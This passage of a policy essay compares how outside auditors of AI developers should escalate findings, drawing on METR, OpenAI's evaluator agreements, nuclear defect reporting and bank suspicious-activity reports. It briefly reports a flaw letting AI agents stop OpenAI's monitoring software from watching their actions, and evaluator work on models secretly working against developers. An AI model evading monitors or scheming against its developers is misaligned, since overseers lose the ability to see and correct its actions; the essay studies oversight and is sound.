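Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the regulator, so the regulator learns of a serious problem without anyone having to decide whether to escalate it. METR's researchers work for METR, and according to reports, their terms allow them to warn the public but do not require them to warn an official.

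METR's access goes beyond AAL-1 and in some respects resembles AAL-3, since its researchers work inside Anthropic and can examine practices across the company. But an AAL-3 auditor would have full access to every model, whereas Anthropic normally withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge as Amodei on 12 September. His company had already tried a smaller version. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the software that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to stop the software from monitoring hundreds of their actions.

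OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using. Keeping the flaws secret until they were fixed was sensible, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, so readers in October had only OpenAI's word for them.

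On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
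| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo that colleagues had dropped successful participants from a trial, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim.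 If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This last gap matters most for an audit. An AAL-2 auditor would review release decisions as well as models, and Apollo's four months of work, though long enough for AAL-2, concern only how models behave and whether OpenAI can detect it.

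Weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator who depends on interviews would learn less from frightened staff, even if the agreement's written terms were good.

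### The White House accord

Both companies' pledges are voluntary. The evaluators have binding contracts, but no law required either company to sign them, and, as reported, neither company has to let the evaluators stay. From January 2027, a developer that seriously misdescribed its evaluators' access could break the Illinois ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it could still reduce that access and say so.

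Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

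It is unclear how firmly the companies committed to outside audits. Tom's Guide describes them as committing to independent auditors, while CNBC says Trump "encouraged" them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording by partnering with an evaluator who measures a model's abilities but doesn't audit the company. CNBC also reported that nobody had settled who would fund the outsiders, how much they could see, or whom they would report to.

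A board committee would at least give an auditor someone to report to if managers wanted to suppress a finding. The 2019 order against Facebook requires the company's privacy committee to meet the assessor every quarter, but signatories of the accord can decide how often their committees meet an auditor.

OpenAI presented its four November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. thezvi finds this reading of the accord plausible and therefore worrying. The accord does not specify the level of access, so OpenAI can satisfy it with a few short pilots while giving evaluators much less access than Altman promised 17 days before he signed it.

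## Which findings should an auditor escalate, and to whom

The companies that signed the White House accord have not settled whom their outside auditors will report to, and auditors elsewhere follow no common practice. The table compares the existing regimes and the AI Assurance Levels proposal. It omits Pieces Technologies and the Hugging Face breach because neither involved an auditor with a duty to escalate.

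| Regime | What triggers escalation | Who must hear | Deadline | May the auditor go outside the company? | Protection for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A (US listed companies) | A likely illegal act that is not clearly inconsequential | The audit committee; the SEC only if the act is material to the accounts and the board fails to act | As soon as practicable; for the SEC, one business day for the company, then one for the auditor | Must in that one case, otherwise generally not | No private lawsuits over the report to the SEC |
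| International ethics code | A breach of law that is not clearly inconsequential | Managers and, where appropriate, the board | No set number of days | May if local law allows; members of the American institute usually need the client's consent | A waiver of the code's own confidentiality duty, plus any local law |
| Facebook's 2019 order | New privacy risks | A committee of independent directors; the FTC gets the finished assessment | Every quarter; every two years | Must give the FTC its papers on request | Only a majority of the committee can remove the assessor |
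| EU platform audits | None, because regulators get the whole report | The platform, which forwards the report | Without undue delay once the report is finished | Only if the Commission asks | The platform may not influence the conclusions |
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | A material deviation from the safety duties | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | 30 days after it receives the report | No express permission | Possibly the general Whistleblower Act, for the audit firm's employees |
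| California's AB 1405 | None | The developer | None | Depends on the contract | Employees may disclose the audit firm's own violations |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposal) | None | The board, executives and "in some cases" regulators | None | Unsettled | An arbitrator settles disputes over cuts |
| METR at Anthropic | None | Nobody outside Anthropic | None | May publish | Anthropic cannot block publication |
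| US nuclear rule on defects | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | A director, who must notify the regulator | Up to 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell the director, then 2 days | Must for defects in its own services, may for anything else | The regulator can withhold a voluntary reporter's identity |

Only two of these regimes can require the firm that finds a problem to tell a regulator unprompted. Section 10A can do so if the effect on the accounts is material, and the nuclear rule can do so regardless of the financial effect.

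### The nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 21

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted Part 21, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, in 1977. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A company must report a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", defined as a loss of safety function that causes a "major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety". The definition does not require that anyone has been hurt, and it sets no financial threshold.

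Suppose a supplier finds that it has sold power plants a batch of relays with the wrong spring. The deadlines run from the day its staff finish the document that first identifies the fault. They have 60 days to work out whether the spring could create a substantial safety hazard. If they need longer, the supplier must send the NRC an interim report by day 60, so it cannot keep the fault private by prolonging the evaluation. If they find that the spring could create such a hazard, they have five working days to tell a director or senior officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 to send a written report. The NRC should therefore hear about the fault within about ten weeks.

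The rule covers safety-related testing, inspection and consulting as well as hardware. A firm that tests reactor parts must report a dangerous defect in its own testing. If it finds a fault but cannot judge the danger, it must tell the buyers or the affected plants within five working days. Some directors face personal penalties if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify the NRC.

Plant operators reported much less than the rule seems to require. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011), companies running at least 28% of the country's reactors reported a defect only if it also had to be reported under a separate rule on events, which generally applies only when a safety function is actually lost. Because a plant usually has spare pumps, a badly designed pump can fail without such a loss, and other plants with the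 same pump may never hear about it. NRC staff found 24 event reports in ten months that pointed to defects nobody had reported under Part 21. The agency had not fined a plant operator for failing to report a defect under Part 21 in at least eight years.

This happened because the NRC tried to save paperwork. In 1991 it let operators meet their duty under the defect rule, Part 21, by evaluating and reporting problems under the event rule. Some operators concluded that they owed no defect report unless there was a reportable event. The inspector general recommended revising Part 21, and seven years later was still tracking three of the audit's five recommendations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2018). The 1991 clause was still in the rule in June 2026. If states that already require developers to report incidents add a duty to report dangerous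 findings, they should require a developer to report a failed test even when it has no injury to report.

Carrier Management (2022) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general thought the agency might be underestimating the number of counterfeit parts in nuclear plants, because plants have to report them only in extraordinary circumstances.

Part 21 has still produced useful warnings. The NRC says reports under the rule have led it to issue numerous notices and bulletins to the industry, though this is the agency's own account. The log in the NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists 37 numbered matters for 2024 and 22 for 2025. They include errors in engineering software as well as faulty valves and relays. Companies can also easily withdraw a false alarm. One plant reported a faulty rupture disc in July 2024 and retracted the report four weeks later.

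### One finding under every regime

The developer in the earlier example may release its model without extra safeguards only if it is 95% confident that the model's success rate on weapons-related tasks is below 20%. In the first test, the model succeeds on 24 tasks out of 100. Staff run the test again, the model succeeds on 11, and the developer publishes only the second result. An auditor later finds the first run in the logs. Managers blame a software fault, but the auditor finds no sign of one in the logs. By now the model has been on sale for a month without the extra safeguards. Nobody has been hurt, and repeating the test properly and adding the safeguards would cost $2 million.

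On the 11 successes alone, the model passes. The two runs together give 35 successes in 200, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 23%, so it fails. Repeating a test until it gives a good result makes it much easier to pass. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get the 12 or fewer successes it needs about once in 40 attempts. If the developer can publish the best of five runs, the chance rises to about one in eight:

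1 − (1 − 0.025)^5 ≈ 0.12

For the hypothetical developer with revenue of $40 billion, $2 million is 1% of the materiality threshold. If the developer were listed and the false statement were illegal, as it will be in Illinois from January 2027, an auditor of its accounts who happened to see the logs would have to tell the audit committee under Section 10A. Section 10A would require nothing further, and the ethics code would permit but not require a report to an authority where local law allowed it.

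An assessment like the ones PwC did for Facebook might not produce a finding. If the company's criterion was that staff test every model before release, either run would satisfy it. An assessor with the powers in the 2019 order would report to the directors' committee within three months, but the regulator might wait up to two years for the finished assessment.

The EU's platform audits do not cover this developer's weapons tests. If they did, the Commission would learn of the false figure when the auditor finished the report. In Illinois, officials would get a copy of the report after the developer did, possibly with the passage on the false figure blacked out. The laws on critical safety incidents would not help, because nobody was hurt and the staff, not the model, were deceptive. Under California's AB 1405, the finding would go into a report that only the developer has to receive.

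An AAL-1 auditor would probably never see the first run, but an AAL-2 auditor could find it and would tell the board and perhaps a regulator. METR's researchers at Anthropic could publish such a finding, but their reported terms would not require them to.

If a nuclear supplier hid a failed valve test in the same way, a director would have to notify the NRC, even if nobody was hurt and the repair was cheap. But the supplier decides whether the valve could create a substantial hazard, so a dishonest evaluation could keep the finding from reaching the NRC. The supplier must keep that evaluation for five years, and NRC inspectors can ask to see it.

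A stricter provision covers nuclear plants under construction. According to the eCFR, the permit holder must report a significant breakdown in quality assurance that could have produced a defect, even if it did not. Hiding a failed test would probably count as such a breakdown. Under an AI law on this model, an auditor would only have to show that the developer's process for reporting weapons tests had broken down, without proving that the system was dangerous.

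### Seven possible triggers

**Severe possible harm to outsiders.** Part 21 and impact materiality both start from harm, whatever its cost to the company. A test result above a stated danger level should be enough to escalate if an expert in the field confirms that the tasks matter. The auditor should not have to estimate the chance of an attack, since nobody has a good way to do so. But almost any frontier model could contribute to some disaster, so a cautious auditor might report every test. Another might report nothing without proof that somebody would misuse the model.

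The ethics code already has a separate rule for imminent breaches. For a developer, evidence that a breach is imminent could be a launch date in the board minutes, or sales records showing that customers already have the model. Leading developers release models so often that a launch is rarely far away. If every launch counted as an emergency, managers would never have time to correct an auditor's mistake.

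**Irreversibility.** None of the regimes in the table uses this as a trigger, but it matters for AI. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back published weights, because anyone can copy them. A dated plan to publish the weights, or signs that someone has stolen them, should be enough evidence of irreversibility. Used alone, this trigger would catch every open release, including harmless ones. It might also miss harm from a hosted model, because users still have the instructions the model gave them before it was switched off.

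**A materially false safety claim.** The auditor needs the published statement, the record that contradicts it, and the decision that the correct figure could change. In the repeated-test case, these are the 11 successes, the log of the first run, and the release rule. This is the easiest of the seven triggers to prove because all three are documents. An auditor could mistake an honest disagreement for a false claim, such as a dispute over which harness gives the right score for GPT-6 Astra, and so should ask for an explanation before reporting. Developers might also respond by publishing fewer figures, so the trigger works best where the law specifies what they must publish.

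**The developer released a model in breach of its own safety threshold.** An auditor can usually establish this from the written threshold, the test result and proof of the release, without judging whether the threshold was wise. But escalating these breaches can be unfair to developers with high standards, who could end up reporting themselves to the state over risks their competitors ignore, while developers with low standards would seldom have a breach to report. A legal minimum standard would reduce that unfairness.

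An auditor who escalates **obstruction** should have to show a dated request for specific records and either a refusal or no answer by the deadline. X, for example, withheld some information from its auditor as privileged. Documenting a refusal or missed deadline takes no judgement about weapons or software, but some refusals are legitimate and some delays are due to incompetence. Deleted or altered records are much more serious. The 2016 nuclear log in the NRC's *Part 21 Reports* has an entry headed "Willful Misconduct and Falsification of Records", so falsification can itself be the subject of a safety report.

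**Failure to correct after notice.** Auditors already have to assess under Section 10A whether managers took timely and appropriate remedial action. The evidence would be the auditor's written notice, the deadline it set, and a claim or product that has not changed. Waiting for a correction before escalating lets honest managers fix a mistake, but it also gives dishonest ones more time to sell a dangerous model. They may also make a token correction, such as changing the figure on the website while leaving the model on sale.

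An auditor can document the developer's conduct, including false claims, breached thresholds, obstruction and failures to correct problems. The severity, imminence and irreversibility of the harm are better guides to how quickly and how far to escalate a finding.

Under a workable rule, the auditor would report any material false claim, breached threshold or serious obstruction to a committee of independent directors within five working days, the period that Part 21 allows for telling a director. If the developer had not corrected the problem within, say, 30 days, the auditor would tell the regulator. The auditor would tell both at once if the directors had approved the deception, or if severe harm was possible and the release was imminent, irreversible or already under way.

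In the repeated-test case, the auditor would tell the regulator within days because the model is on sale. If the auditor had found the first run three months before the launch, the directors would have had 30 days to fix the problem. The public should also get the corrected figure, since the developer published the false one. The public does not need the details of the weapons tasks, and the auditor should not announce the finding before someone has had a chance to contain the danger.

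### Who should have the duty?

Auditors of accounts who come across a false safety claim by chance should probably tell the audit committee, even where no law has been broken, since doing so would take very little effort. Those who think auditors should keep to financial matters point out that they are trained in accounting, that their work gives them little reason to open a test log, and that a duty to escalate safety failures might lead the public to believe somebody had looked for them. This is a good argument against requiring auditors to search for false claims, but a weaker one for staying silent about those they happen to find.

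A broader duty would cover everyone who gives assurance on a safety claim, including technical evaluators, who are the ones with a reason to find the first run. A developer could not then avoid the duty by hiring an evaluator instead of an accountant, and an auditor who reported a client would not lose work to a competitor who promised to keep quiet. British law already requires bank auditors to report some breaches to the regulator. Part 21 covers firms that only test or inspect.

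The third view leaves escalation to regulators and employees. The staff who ran the test twice knew about the bad result before any auditor did. A regulator can compel evidence and may be able to stop a release. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need deep access. It also describes auditors chosen by the client as lenient. But the paper does not measure how well the regimes work, and it estimates that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Employees would take a personal risk by reporting their own employer, and three researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information.

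The case for a duty on all assurance providers depends partly on their competence. An accountant can compare 11 successes with a log that shows 24, but cannot tell whether the tasks would help anyone make a weapon. Part 21 requires a supplier that cannot judge a fault to pass it on quickly to someone who may be able to. An AI auditor could likewise report the discrepancy to the regulator, which would need to employ scientists to assess the danger.

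If developers know that an evaluator must report them, they may show the evaluator less, and their employees may not mention an earlier test run in conversation. The loss of candour would be greatest in voluntary evaluations, because developers can decline them. A legal right of access would help with records but not with conversations. The duty to report could therefore apply only to findings that the auditor can support with documents or test results. If an employee mentioned an earlier run, the auditor could request the log and would have to report the finding only if the log supported it.

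Reporting a finding to a regulator poses less risk to confidentiality than publishing it. The NRC publishes a log that names each notifier and describes the defect in one line. An AI regulator could publish a similar description and keep the method for defeating a model's safeguards out of its public records.

Auditors would also need protection from lawsuits. The law could bar claims, including for breach of contract, against anyone who reports in good faith. Britain bars claims that an auditor breached a duty to a financial client by making such a report. But if the law also imposed heavy penalties for failing to report, auditors would have a reason to report everything.

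### What banks' reports show about over-reporting

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks have good reason to file too many. Thomson Reuters' *Suspicious Activity Reports 2023* (2023) points out that filing a report with thin evidence carries no regulatory risk, while missing one can bring painful penalties. FinCEN's own penalties came to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

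The National Law Review quotes a study of six jurisdictions in which past and present heads of the agencies that receive these reports said 80% to 90% of them had no operational value to active investigations. Mondaq warns that excess reports can delay investigators' review of urgent evidence.

Official figures look much better because they count investigations instead of reports. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in fiscal 2025 involved a main suspect who appeared in at least one bank or cash filing, and 11.7% began with such a filing. Both sets of figures can be right, since most investigations may use a report even if most reports are never used. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes link suspects to about 20,000 of the year's suspicious-activity reports, or 0.4% of the total, though hundreds of other agencies can also search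 the reports. Nobody has measured the reports' full value well. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Justice Department's first statistics on how the reports are used left out two agencies that track some of that use.

A higher money threshold would not solve the problem. Banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. According to GAO figures, doubling that amount would have cut these reports by only 21% in 2018. Doubling the threshold for large cash transactions would have cut those reports by 65%, because banks file them automatically above a fixed sum. Suspicion depends on judgement, so the evidence that a filer needs probably matters more than the threshold. An AI law might likewise prevent more pointless reports by requiring auditors to attach the false claim and the record that contradicts it than by raising the number of possible deaths that triggers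 a report.

The nuclear industry has had the opposite problem, with some operators reporting too little. Its companies evaluate a defect before they report it, and the NRC receives a few dozen reports a year. The difference in volume is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are about 335,000 registered filers of financial reports and only around a hundred reactors. AI is much closer to the nuclear industry in size. If ten developers each had two auditors, and each auditor made three reports a year, a regulator would receive 60 and could read them all, unless each contained 200 trivial discrepancies.

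The law could penalize auditors more narrowly than it does banks, by punishing them only for knowingly withholding a finding that met a trigger. Auditors would then have less reason to report every doubt, because an honest mistake would carry no fine. But some would not look closely, to avoid knowing about such findings. The law would also have to require certain checks, such as comparing the published tests with the logs of every run.

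Companies can also use reporting as an excuse to carry on. According to BuzzFeed News, experts complain that a bank can flag a suspicious transaction, process it anyway and profit from it, with little fear of prosecution. A developer could similarly let its auditor report the hidden test, then keep selling the model while the regulator reviewed the report. The law should state that a report does not give the developer permission to continue, and set a deadline for the regulator to decide whether the model can stay on the market.
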